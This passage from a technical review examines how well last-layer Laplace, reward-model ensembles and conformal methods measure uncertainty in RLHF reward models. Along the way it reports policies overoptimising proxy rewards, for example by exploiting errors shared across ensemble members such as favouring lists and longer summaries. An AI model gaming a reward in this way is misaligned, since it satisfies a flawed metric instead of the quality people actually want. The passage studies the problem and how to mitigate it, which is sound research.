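A standard Bayesian last layer has $I$ in place of $(I + A^\top A)^{-1}$. Since $A^\top A$ can't be negative in any direction, $(I + A^\top A)^{-1}$ is never larger than $I$. The variance after inversion is therefore never smaller than the standard one, which is the paper's main theorem.

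The formula also shows that the correction is limited, because it only widens the prior on the head. For example, with one feature of value 1 and $A = 2$, the correction raises the prior variance from 1 to 5. The table shows how the standard deviation changes as the data become more informative.

| Information from the data | Standard last layer | Corrected | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.24 | 124% |
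| 1 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 29% |
| 10 | 0.302 | 0.313 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.0995 | 0.0999 | 0.4% |

In the joint-variance formula, by contrast, the backbone's share of the variance does not shrink relative to the head's as the dataset grows, if both are trained on that dataset. The correction is therefore useful mainly when data are scarce or an input is unlike the training data.

### What the projection throws away

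The least-squares step keeps the part of $g(x)$ that the last-layer features can predict and discards the residual. In the joint formula, that residual produces the missing variance.

In the earlier two-parameter example, two pairs with the same feature difference had different correct variances, 0.0100 and 0.0233, because their derivatives with respect to the backbone parameter were 0.5 and −0.5. The projection predicts a derivative of 0.5 for both pairs because they have the same last-layer features. With a prior variance of 1 on each parameter, the corrected method gives both pairs a variance of 0.0099.

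If the backbone maps a strange response to the same features as an ordinary good one, the two responses get the same reward and the same uncertainty. This happens with any score computed only from last-layer features, including both weighted and unweighted Laplace.

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues prove that the projection loses nothing on the training data if the gradient vectors span no more dimensions than the last-layer features. More generally, they bound the error in the variance by the size of the residuals on the training and test inputs. In their networks, a few directions account for most of the variation in the gradients. They acknowledge that this alone doesn't show the last-layer features capture those directions, but they expect the residuals to be small.

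### How much the correction helped

The experiments cover regression, image classification and a decision problem, but no reward models. The regression networks had two hidden layers of 50 units. The comparison includes a variational last layer, which also treats only the last layer as uncertain but finds that layer's distribution by optimisation instead of from the curvature at the posterior's peak.

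| Test | Standard last layer | Corrected | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing, loss | 2.78 | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Concrete strength, loss | 3.39 | 3.10 | 3.19 |
| Energy use, loss | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Power output, loss | 2.82 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| Wine quality, loss | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Telling white wine from red, AUROC | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Decision problem, easiest version, regret | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
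| Decision problem, hardest version, regret | 55.80 | 21.80 | 24.44 |

The loss is the negative log-likelihood of held-out outcomes, so lower is better. An improvement of 0.29, as for concrete, means the model gave the actual outcomes about 34% more probability density on average. AUROC is the chance that an unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Regret measures how much reward the system lost by choosing poorly among five actions, relative to choosing at random.

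The correction beat the standard last layer in every row. Computing it from a random 40% of the training data made almost no difference in the regressions. But the variational method came close to the correction in several rows without using any gradients from earlier layers. That suggests some of the gain comes from a better-chosen distribution for the head, which a standard last layer with a tuned prior might also achieve.

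On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.046 to 0.029. Last-layer Laplace had a gap of 0.044. Dropout, which randomly switches off units throughout the network, had the smallest gap, 0.013. None of these tests measures how often intervals contain the true value of the underlying function, which is what matters for a reward.

### Letting part of the backbone vary

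An older approach applies Laplace to more of the network. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, fine-tuned reward models with low-rank adapters and then fitted a Gaussian posterior to the adapter weights. With $\Sigma$ as the posterior covariance and $g(x,y)$ now the gradient of the reward with respect to the adapter weights, the variance of a reward is

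$$\Lambda(x,y) = g(x,y)^\top\,\Sigma\,g(x,y).$$

The gradient depends on activations inside the backbone, so two responses with identical last-layer features can have different variances, which is an advantage over last-layer methods. If preference training changes only the adapters in the backbone, they are also the right part of it to treat as uncertain.

A Laplace approximation over the adapter weights is still an approximation around one trained solution. Adapters can easily have more weights than there are comparisons, and in directions the data do not determine, the variance again depends on the analyst's choice of $\lambda$.

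Yang and colleagues tested the variances in best-of-N sampling. They treated a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true reward and used it to label the training pairs for a proxy model with 70 million parameters. A language model generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers selected responses by the proxy's reward minus a penalty, either $k\sqrt{\Lambda}$ or $k\Lambda$, for several values of $k$.

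Without a penalty, the true reward of the selected response rose at first and then declined as N grew, while the proxy reward kept rising. Both penalties reduced this decline, and the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better at small N. Averaging several reward models also helped considerably, and adding the Laplace penalty to the average helped further. These results are evidence that the variances help identify some overrated responses, but not that the intervals have correct coverage, because $k$ can compensate for variances that are all too small or all too large.

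The penalty also uses the variance of a single reward, so $\Lambda$ includes error shared by all responses to a prompt, although that error doesn't affect which response is best.

### A frozen backbone in theory and practice

The case for last-layer Laplace is strongest when the backbone is frozen. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) computes the exact Hessian for a head of about 512 parameters on a frozen language model and uses the uncertainty to decide which pairs of responses to have labelled.

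In their language-model experiment, however, they also trained the last two layers, which have about 6 million parameters, roughly 12,000 times as many as the Laplace approximation covers. The first experiment used 1,400 preferences, far too few to determine so many parameters, so other labels could plausibly have produced quite different features.

Choosing pairs this way improved the reward model. With 1,400 preferences, the best setting averaged 59.7% accuracy on new pairs over three runs, against 56.1% when the pairs were chosen at random. With 3,500 preferences, a single run reached 63.5%, against 54.9% for random choice. Cercola and colleagues call their uncertainty estimates calibrated, but they report only accuracy, which doesn't measure calibration.

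The accuracy figures are also weak evidence about the quality of the variances. Each new query pairs a leading response with a rival, and a setting controls whether the method chooses the rival for its high predicted score or for the variance of the predicted preference. With 3,500 preferences, the best result came from ignoring the variance when choosing the rival. The method still used the posterior to choose the leading response, by drawing random rewards from it.

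### Is a good ranking enough?

Defenders of last-layer methods can reply that many applications don't need coverage. To choose which pairs to label, or which responses to send to a human, a developer only needs to rank rewards by uncertainty, and multiplying every standard deviation by three would not change the ranking. Even a penalty on uncertain rewards can work if the developer tunes its size.

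There is some evidence for this. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model against a proxy reward and recorded its responses every ten steps. Their last-layer score rose as the gap between the proxy and a larger "gold" reward model widened, on both a dialogue dataset and a summarisation dataset. However, the gap and the score both tend to grow over a training run as the responses drift away from the training data, so this is a weaker test than ranking responses to the same prompt.

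Penalising each response by this score also gave somewhat better language models. On summarisation, the model trained with the penalty won 50 of 100 comparisons against the ordinarily trained one and lost 30. On dialogue, it won 67 of 200 and lost 54, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues' full method, AdvPO, which looks for the worst plausible head weights for the average response, did better. When Ono and colleagues reimplemented AdvPO, the win rate against human-written summaries rose from 21.0% to 47.0% with one small model but fell from 66.9% to 58.1% with another.

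Ono and colleagues also tested a head-only score on reward models whose backbones had been fine-tuned. For each response, they divided the size of its advantage (its reward minus the average for the same prompt) by the distance of its features from the average features. A low score means a small change in the head would flip the sign of the advantage. They then added random noise to every parameter and measured how often each sign stayed the same. The rank correlation between this rate and the score was 0.72, so the head-only score predicted much of the whole network's sensitivity. The signs also matched the gold model's more often for responses with higher scores.

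But the score has the size of the advantage in its numerator, and a large advantage is harder to flip whatever the uncertainty. Some of the correlation must come from this, so 0.72 probably overstates how well the feature distance alone would rank responses. Random noise in the parameters also differs from the variation caused by a new set of labels, which would move the parameters much more in some directions than in others.

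Ono and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, changing the whole network can flip the sign of a reward difference at least as easily as changing the head alone. They note that this doesn't guarantee that reward differences rank in the same order in both cases. Suppose one reward difference has a variance of 0.08 from the head and 0.09 from the backbone, and another has 0.10 and 0.01. Last-layer Laplace ranks the second as more uncertain, even though the first has the larger total variance (0.17 versus 0.11).

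The image experiments by Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues show that the ranking can be poor in practice. Last-layer Laplace separated CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.84. For CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training images, its AUROC was only 0.55. The corrected last layer reached 0.91 and 0.65. Ranking by last-layer uncertainty therefore seems reasonable for finding responses that are obviously unlike the training data, but much less reliable for unfamiliar responses that the backbone represents as familiar.

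## Does disagreement within an ensemble measure the missing uncertainty?

Last-layer Laplace uses a single trained backbone, so it cannot show how much the scores would change with a different one. To build an ensemble, a developer trains several reward models, or several heads, and treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* computes bounds as the members' average score plus or minus a multiple of their standard deviation. Whether these bounds include error in the features depends on what the developer allows to differ between members.

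### What each design allows to vary

Let $\hat r$ be the estimated reward difference for a pair of responses, and $B$ the backbone behind it. The law of total variance splits the variance of $\hat r$ in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r) = E[\mathrm{Var}(\hat r \mid B)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[\hat r \mid B]).$$

The first term is the average variance for a given backbone, and the second is the variance between backbones. In the running example, where the estimated difference is 0.7, they are 0.08 and 0.09. An ensemble of heads on one backbone holds $B$ fixed, so it can estimate at most the first term, however many heads it has. Other designs can estimate part of the second term.

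| Members | What differs between them | What they all share |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on one backbone | Head weights | All features |
| Separate low-rank adapters | Head and a restricted change to the features | Pretrained weights |
| Separate full fine-tuning runs | Head and features in every layer | Starting point of the backbone |
| Separate pretraining runs | Starting point, head and features | Usually the architecture, source of text and preferences |

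The starting point matters because, to a first approximation, gradient training moves parameters only in directions that affect the training comparisons. In the other directions, called flat, the parameters keep their starting values. Backbones fine-tuned from one pretrained model share those values, so the flat directions add nothing to their disagreement, even when the reward of a new response depends on them. Separately pretrained backbones start from different values, so they can disagree about such a response.

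An interval for the true reward should include the variation between pretraining runs, but an interval for one frozen backbone's projection target should not.

### Random seeds and resampled preferences

In many ensembles, the members differ only in their random seeds, which set the initial head weights and the order of the data. A confidence interval reflects how much the estimate would vary with new labels, and changing the seed does not change the labels. With a frozen backbone and comparisons that vary in every direction, five linear heads trained to convergence from different seeds reach the same weights, so their disagreement is zero, even though the standard error in the running example is 0.283.

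*RewardUQ* keeps its heads apart by penalising each one for moving away from its random starting weights. The resulting spread depends on the penalty and on the spread of those starting weights. Take a linear head with one weight, 100 units of information from the data, a penalty worth one more unit, and starting weights with variance 1. The heads' standard deviation is then about 0.01, but the standard error due to the labels is about 0.10. (The heads in *RewardUQ* are small neural networks, which can also differ by settling in different solutions.)

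Bootstrapping varies the data instead, by training each member on its own random resample of the preferences. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) gave every comparison a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability, separately for each member. Adding this bootstrap to the one-weight example raises the standard deviation to 0.0995, the same as the last-layer Laplace figure.

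If each ensemble member fine-tunes its own backbone on resampled data, the features can change with the data too. This is as close as an ensemble gets to redrawing the preferences, but it has no general guarantee, given Leeb and Pötscher's results on resampling after model selection. Resampling, like splitting, should also keep each annotator's comparisons together.

Weights of 0 and 2 reduce accuracy because they discard, on average, half the comparisons for each member. For this reason, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained every member on all the data and varied only the seed in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*.

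### Centring the rewards first

Preferences don't determine the constant added to every score for a prompt, so each ensemble member can learn a different one. Suppose three members score two responses to the same prompt at 1.0 and 0.3, 5.0 and 4.3, and −3.0 and −3.7. The difference is 0.7 for all three members, but the standard deviation of each response's score across members is 4.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, penalise the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which pulls the pair's average towards zero. They point out that without this penalty the minimum or median over members is meaningless, since each member can shift all its rewards for a prompt by a different constant. The plain average still ranks responses to one prompt correctly, because the members' constants combine into a single constant for that prompt. *RewardUQ* uses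 the same penalty and calls it crucial but often overlooked.

The penalty acts on training pairs, so it doesn't guarantee that the ensemble members share a zero point on a new prompt. It is safer to compute each member's reward difference first and then take the standard deviation of those differences. Gleave and Irving avoided the problem by measuring disagreement about the preference probability, in which the constants cancel.

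### Why the spread of five members is not an interval

Suppose each of $K$ members has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two members' errors have correlation $\rho$. If $\bar e$ is the error of their average and $s^2$ the sample variance of their scores, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\rho\right), \qquad E[s^2] = \sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) bases its analysis of reward models and AI judges on these two identities. It defines the variance across candidate responses to a prompt. A confidence interval concerns variance across repeated training runs, but the algebra is the same.

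As members are added, the variance of the average falls towards $\rho\sigma^2$, the variance of the error they share. The expected disagreement depends only on the error specific to each member, which averaging reduces, so it cannot be used to estimate the size of the shared error.

The table shows what this means for five members with normal errors and $\sigma^2 = 1$. The effective number of members is the number of independent members whose average would have the same variance. The last column gives the coverage of an interval extending 1.96 sample standard deviations either side of the average.

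| Correlation | Variance of the average | Expected disagreement | Effective number of members | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.7 | 85% |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 45% |

The errors of bootstrapped heads on known features have a correlation of about 0.5, because all the heads share the sampling error of the original labels and each adds an error of similar size from its own resample. With many members, the disagreement therefore matches the variance of the average, which is why the bootstrap works. With five members, the average still contains some resampling noise, and the standard deviation is a rough estimate that can easily be from 35% to 167% of the true value. An interval with 95% coverage would then need a multiplier of 3.04 instead of 1.96.

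In an ensemble that varies only the seed, the correlation need not be 0.5. An interval that uses the same multiple of the standard deviation could then be much too wide or much too narrow, and you couldn't tell which from the scores.

### Does disagreement predict error?

Gleave and Irving fine-tuned ensembles on people's comparisons of summaries, starting from a single language model with 417 million parameters. They first tested whether disagreement could help choose which comparisons to label. At each step, they drew 16 comparisons at random and chose one to label, until they had 4,096 labels. Choosing the comparison on which the members disagreed most did not make the ensemble significantly more accurate than choosing at random. Thompson sampling, which follows the predictions of one randomly picked member, did no better.

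To examine the uncertainty estimates directly, Gleave and Irving trained an "oracle" model on the full dataset and used it to generate new labels, so they knew the true preference probability for every pair. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error rose from 0.25 with 3 members to 0.36 with 42. Bootstrapping made no significant difference. They concluded that the estimates were poor, and suspected that the members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model.

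The low correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because any single error is partly chance. Suppose errors are normal and the logarithm of their variance has a standard deviation of 1 across pairs, so variances typically differ from the median by a factor of about 2.7. Then even the exact variances would correlate with the squared errors at only 0.41, both on a log scale. Estimating the variances from 3 ensemble members would lower the correlation to 0.25, and estimating them from 42 would lower it to 0.40. A perfectly calibrated ensemble could therefore have produced similar results.

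Correlation also doesn't depend on the overall size of the disagreement. Comparing the average squared error with the average disagreement would have been a better test of whether the ensemble missed part of the variance. The ensemble's combined preference probabilities were well calibrated, but this is weak evidence about epistemic uncertainty, because those probabilities also reflect noise in people's choices.

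### How much a shared pretrained model hides

Eisenstein and colleagues tested the suspicion about shared pretraining. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one into five reward models per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary validation data for the two preference tasks, the reward models' accuracy had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point.

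The differences appeared when one reward model chose the best of many responses and the others scored its choice. The table gives average scores for the best of 64 summaries and the best of 32 dialogue responses. The last column divides the score gap between the choosing model and models that share its pretraining by the gap between it and those that don't.

| Task and size | Choosing model | Same pretraining | Different pretraining | Share of the gap revealed |
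|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 | 27% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 | 29% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 47% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 2.27 | 2.14 | 1.91 | 36% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 2.29 | 2.13 | 1.96 | 48% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 2.29 | 2.10 | 1.96 | 59% |

Comparing fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model therefore reveals some of the overrating, but in five of the six cases it reveals less than half as much as comparing separately pretrained models. These are differences in average scores, so they can't be read directly as variances. The separately pretrained models learned from the same preferences, so their lower scores may still be too high.

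More recent evidence from ordinary language models points the same way. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, split a training run into branches at different points and compared the branches' disagreement with that of fully independent runs. If the branches share a fraction $f$ of their training, the share of disagreement lost is roughly

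$$0.857\,f^{0.445}.$$

Branching halfway through training loses about 63% of the disagreement between independent runs. Extrapolating to branches that share 90% of their training gives a loss of 82%. Low-rank adapters reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four. For adapters added to a model 62.5% of the way through training, the formula implies that only about 8% to 15% of the disagreement between independent runs remains.

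These models predict text, and preference training adds a new task and a new head, so the percentages may not carry over to reward models. Still, the percentages suggest that an adapter ensemble can miss most of the variation even when every layer can vary.

Training ensemble members to disagree more does not solve the problem. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a training term that rewarded diversity, disagreement rose, but the members became less accurate, which largely cancelled the benefit.

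### Errors that every member shares

Reward models from separate pretraining runs still share some mistakes. After reinforcement learning against Eisenstein and colleagues' ensemble, about half of the dialogue responses contained lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. In another task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

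The ensemble members rewarded the same habits. In the summary data, preferred responses were slightly longer than rejected ones, so each member could learn that longer was better and extrapolate far beyond the lengths it was trained on. Resampling the preferences would probably not reveal this error either, because most resamples contain the same pattern.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the members' scores alone can reveal an error they all share. Write member $k$'s score as $r_k = q + e_k$, where $q$ is the true quality and $e_k$ the error. For any function $h$ of the prompt and response,

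$$r_k = (q+h) + (e_k-h).$$

For example, every model in the ensemble might overrate lists by 0.5. The scores would be the same if lists really were 0.5 better and the models had made no such error. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as new human labels, or an assumption about the errors.

Afrin and Shihab estimated that averaging four reward models from three families reduced error variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent models would, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.55 between the models' errors. But they used a fifth reward model's score as the true quality. Independent noise in that score would appear as an error shared by all four models, making the estimated correlation too high. If the fifth model made the same mistakes as the other four, the estimate would be too low.

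They show that comparing the scores with two separate measures of quality removes the first problem if the two measures have independent errors. Suitable measures are hard to find. On open-ended prompts, the two reward models they tried as measures had a rank correlation of −0.21. They also derived an upper bound on the error variance that remains after averaging, but with 80 pairs of answers to maths problems it was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful bound would need about 100,000 pairs.

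On this evidence, an ensemble of any design captures at most part of the feature uncertainty, and a developer cannot work out the missing part from the scores. Heads that share one backbone capture none of it. Fine-tuning on resampled preferences can capture some of the labels' effect on the features, and separate pretraining runs add variation that fine-tuning alone misses. Scale may help, since Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' fits suggest that disagreement between independently trained language models accounts for a growing share of their avoidable error as the models get larger.

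### Better policies are a separate matter

An ensemble can still improve the language model trained against it, because averaging makes the reward more accurate. Some of the best evidence for ensembles shows this kind of improvement.

Coste and colleagues treated a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true reward and trained five smaller models on its preferences. All five started from the same pretrained model. The researchers compared the plain average with the lowest of the five scores and with a penalty on disagreement,

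$$\bar r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2.$$

When choosing the best of up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles improved the final true reward over the average single model by up to about 30%, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were flipped. With the flipped labels, the true reward eventually declined when responses were ranked by the ensemble's average score, but not when they were ranked by the lowest score or with a penalty for disagreement. Disagreement therefore gave some useful information about which responses the models overrated.

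Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation on their own, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably reduced performance.

With noisy labels, disagreement grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained against the average, but by only about 20% when it trained against the disagreement penalty. The penalty therefore steered the model towards responses on which the members agreed, but the members could still be wrong about those responses, because all five had learned from the same flipped labels.

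Eisenstein and colleagues found less benefit from using disagreement. When their largest ensemble of separately pretrained models chose summaries by average reward, those summaries beat the original model's 90.0% of the time. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average gave 89.5%. An ensemble of fine-tuning runs reached 87.3% with the average, and single models reached 85.3%. Subtracting the standard deviation helped slightly, and only with smaller models. This may partly explain why Coste and colleagues found more benefit, since their main experiments used reward models with 44 million parameters. Eisenstein and colleagues judged the summaries with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' errors.

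Afrin and Shihab also found that averaging helped. On 120 maths problems, the average of five reward models selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. No other way of combining the scores, including taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement, was clearly better than the plain average. Only 3% of the language model's answers were correct, so small differences between these rules would have been hard to detect.

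A reward model can improve policies without measuring disagreement. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) trained a reward model with several parallel sub-networks, then merged them into one network that outputs a single score. Policies trained with reinforcement learning against the merged model generally scored higher on a larger "gold" reward model than policies trained against ensembles of four seeds, whether the ensembles used the average score, the lowest score or a disagreement penalty. The ordinary single reward model was a weak baseline, with 44.6% accuracy on one set of helpfulness comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The seed ensembles reached about 55% on that set, and the best merged model reached 57.6%.

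## Do conformal methods avoid the problem?

New human labels can reveal an error that all members of an ensemble share and that their scores therefore can't show. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, uses labels kept out of training to measure how far a model's predictions usually miss, and sets the width of its intervals to match. It needs no formula for the error in the features. But it can't calibrate intervals for the reward itself, because it needs observed values to compare with the predictions and nobody observes the reward.

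### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version works with numerical outcomes. Suppose annotators rate responses from 0 to 4 and a network predicts the ratings. To get 80% intervals, a developer does the following.

1. Set aside some rated responses, here nine, as a calibration set, and train the network on the rest.
2. Predict the nine ratings and sort the absolute errors: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.6.
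3. Multiply the target coverage by one more than the number of calibration responses, rounding up. Here 0.8 × 10 = 8, so take the eighth smallest error, 1.2.
4. For a new response, report the prediction plus or minus 1.2. If the prediction is 2.5, the interval runs from 1.3 to 3.7.

A 90% interval would use the ninth error, 1.6. A 95% interval would use the tenth, but there are only nine, so the interval is infinite. A finite 95% interval requires at least 19 calibration responses.

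If the new response comes from the same source as the other nine, its error is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth when the ten errors are sorted by size. It is therefore among the eight smallest with probability 80%, in which case the interval contains the rating. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives the proof of this guarantee under exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration and new data is equally probable.

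This argument holds however the network learned its features. If the backbone missed something important, the calibration errors are large and the interval is wide. The calibration data must not be used in training or in choosing the backbone, as with splitting the preferences to fit a reward head. A network that had memorised the nine ratings would have zero error on each, so its intervals would have zero width.

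Ratings from one annotator tend to resemble each other, which can break exchangeability. If new responses will come from new annotators, calibrating on one randomly chosen rating per annotator restores it.

The 80% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 100 calibration responses and a 90% target, the coverage a developer gets has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across these sets.

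### A rating is not a reward

Suppose the reward is the average rating that a response would get from all annotators. The network's error in predicting this average has a variance of 0.17, as in the running example, with 0.09 of it from the backbone. Individual ratings vary around the average with a variance of 1. If both the error and this variation are normally distributed, a 95% conformal interval for one rating extends about 2.12 on either side of the prediction, while 0.81 would be enough for the average. Removing the backbone's error would narrow the conformal interval by only 4%. The interval has correct coverage for individual ratings, but its width mostly reflects disagreement between annotators.

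Sets for ratings can be wide in practice too. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) calibrated a language model that rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. With a 90% coverage target, its sets covered 94.7% of the ratings but contained three of the five possible ratings on average.

A conformal interval that covers annotators' ratings isn't guaranteed to cover the actual quality of the answers. If annotators overrate long answers by a point, a network trained on their ratings will too, and the calibration errors won't show this bias.

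### What a set for a preference label can tell us

A conformal set for a choice between two responses, A and B, contains only A, only B, both, or occasionally neither. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) treats a set containing both as an abstention.

Suppose 95% of annotators agree on half of the pairs and 60% agree on the other half, and the model knows these probabilities exactly. With a 90% target, the usual method gives one response for each clear pair and both responses for each contested pair, so coverage is 97.5%. With a 75% target, it gives one response for every pair. Average coverage is then 77.5%, but coverage on the contested pairs is only 60%. *SCOPE* (2026) instead guarantees a limit on the error rate among the judgments that the system accepts.

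Neither guarantee measures the strength of a preference. The set is the same whether 96% or 99.9% of annotators prefer A, even though the reward difference is about 3.2 in the first case and 6.9 in the second.

An interval for the preference probability would be more useful, but Barber (2020) proves in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* that it cannot be both narrow and free of assumptions. When the same pair almost never appears twice, any method that covers the probability 95% of the time under every distribution must also cover the label, coded as 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time. If every pair had a preference probability of 60%, the average interval would be at least 0.94 long, however many comparisons the developer collected. This minimum falls to 0.79 when the probability is 88% and to 0.20 when it is 98%.

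The consequence is worse for reward differences. Probabilities of 0 and 1 correspond to infinite differences, so the interval would be infinitely long at least 95% of the time. Assuming the Bradley–Terry model does not help by itself, because if each prompt appears in only one comparison, any set of preference probabilities is consistent with some reward function.

The developer can avoid this problem by collecting many labels for each calibration pair. With 50 annotators per pair, the observed share preferring A has a standard error of at most 0.07, so the developer can calibrate against the share instead of a single choice. Two hundred such pairs would require 10,000 labels, but a new pair would need none.

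### Average coverage can hide bad coverage

If 5% of prompts are legal questions, 95% intervals could miss the rating of every legal answer and still achieve 95% coverage on average by containing all the other ratings. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, call this average guarantee marginal coverage. Conditional coverage is the stronger property that the interval contains the rating 95% of the time for each individual input.

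A developer can let the interval width vary across responses by dividing each calibration error by a standard deviation from last-layer Laplace or an ensemble, then multiplying the conformal quantile of these ratios by the new response's standard deviation. This corrects the overall size of the standard deviations but not their relative sizes. Suppose the fixed-feature variance is 0.08 for every response, which is correct for half of them, while the other half have a true variance of 0.17 because of feature error that the fixed-feature variance omits. If we could observe outcomes without noise, conformal calibration would make the 95% intervals about 27% wider, and they would then cover about 99% of the first half and 91% of the second.

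No method can guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions unless its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input. The reason is that no calibration response is identical to the new one, so the data can't rule out that this particular response behaves differently. (The theorem concerns continuous inputs. Text is discrete, but a long response hardly ever recurs, so the practical difficulty is the same.)

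Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker guarantee: 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. An ordinary 99.5% interval achieves this, because even if all its misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. Their main theorem shows that no method can do essentially better. For groups as small as 1%, the developer would need a 99.95% interval, which is finite only with at least 1,999 calibration responses.

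Conformal methods can give practical guarantees for a limited set of groups chosen in advance. For example, a developer who cares about legal questions can calibrate on legal questions alone. This doesn't help if the reward model is weak on inputs that nobody thought to define as a group.

### Ratings in place of rewards

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings from three datasets as the true reward: helpfulness in HelpSteer, the overall score in UltraFeedback and the severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. Its method, UARM, trains a network to predict quantiles of the rating instead of a single number. Eleven quantiles, for example, form the edges of ten bins, each of which should contain the rating 10% of the time.

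For each calibration response, the method takes the narrowest bin, then the narrowest pair of adjacent bins, and so on, until the block contains the actual rating. It then picks the number of bins, say nine, that is enough for 90% of the calibration responses. The interval for a new response is that response's narrowest block of nine adjacent bins, so it is wide where the predicted quantiles are far apart.

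Pan and colleagues prove that these intervals cover the rating at least 90% of the time on average if the new response is exchangeable with the calibration data. The proof also needs each block to contain the shorter ones, which the theorem doesn't assume. For example, if the bins have widths 1, 5, 1.5 and 1.5, the narrowest single bin is the first, but the narrowest pair is the last two. A rating in the first bin counts as needing only one bin, yet the two-bin interval doesn't contain it. Using the union of all blocks up to the chosen size would fix this.

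A second theorem gives approximate conditional coverage in large samples. It avoids the impossibility result by assuming that the network's quantiles converge to the true ones and that the distribution of ratings has a single peak. The first assumption takes for granted what we wanted to find out, which is whether the network has learned the right distribution for nearly every response, so the theorem doesn't protect against features that remain wrong.

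UARM uses the intervals in GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several responses to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average. UARM gives less weight to responses with wide intervals. But these are prediction intervals, so disagreement between annotators can lower a response's weight. The conversion from width to noise also looks wrong. Pan and colleagues divide the full width of a 90% interval by 1.64 to get a standard deviation. Under the normal distribution they assume, the full width is twice 1.64 standard deviations, so their noise variance is four times too large.

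The experiments test how well the widths rank responses. For each method, Pan and colleagues measured prediction accuracy on the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty. On UltraFeedback, UARM explained 79.4% of the variance in ratings, against 77.0% for the best competitor. On HelpSteer the figures were 54.3% and 52.7%, and on PKU-SafeRLHF 98.5% and 95.5%. These percentages are hard to compare because each method's half contains different responses. Absolute errors are easier to compare, and UARM's were also the lowest. Pan and colleagues don't report coverage, and all their results are for fixed datasets. They leave broader tests in reinforcement learning to future work and acknowledge that severe shifts during training may make the intervals unreliable.

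### Typical answers in place of good ones

*Conformal Feedback Alignment* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calibrates how typical an answer is of the language model that wrote it, rather than estimating an interval for the reward. If the model's token probabilities are available, an answer is less typical when the model gave it a lower probability. Otherwise, typicality depends on how often the answer appears among repeated samples, how varied the samples are and how closely the answer resembles the most common one.

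The method uses 100 calibration examples per dataset to build two sets of answers, with target coverage of 50% and 80%. In training, a pair of answers from the same set is weighted by that set's target coverage, and a pair from different sets by the average of the two. Chen and colleagues regard the set with higher coverage as more reliable, but that reasoning seems mistaken for individual answers. If both sets use the same score, the 80% set is more likely to contain a correct answer because it also admits less typical answers, and each of those added answers deserves less trust.

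The only guarantee is the ordinary one, that a set contains a correct answer with the stated probability. No theorem connects the weights to rewards or to the accuracy of preference labels. A typical answer can still be bad, particularly if the language model makes the same mistake every time.

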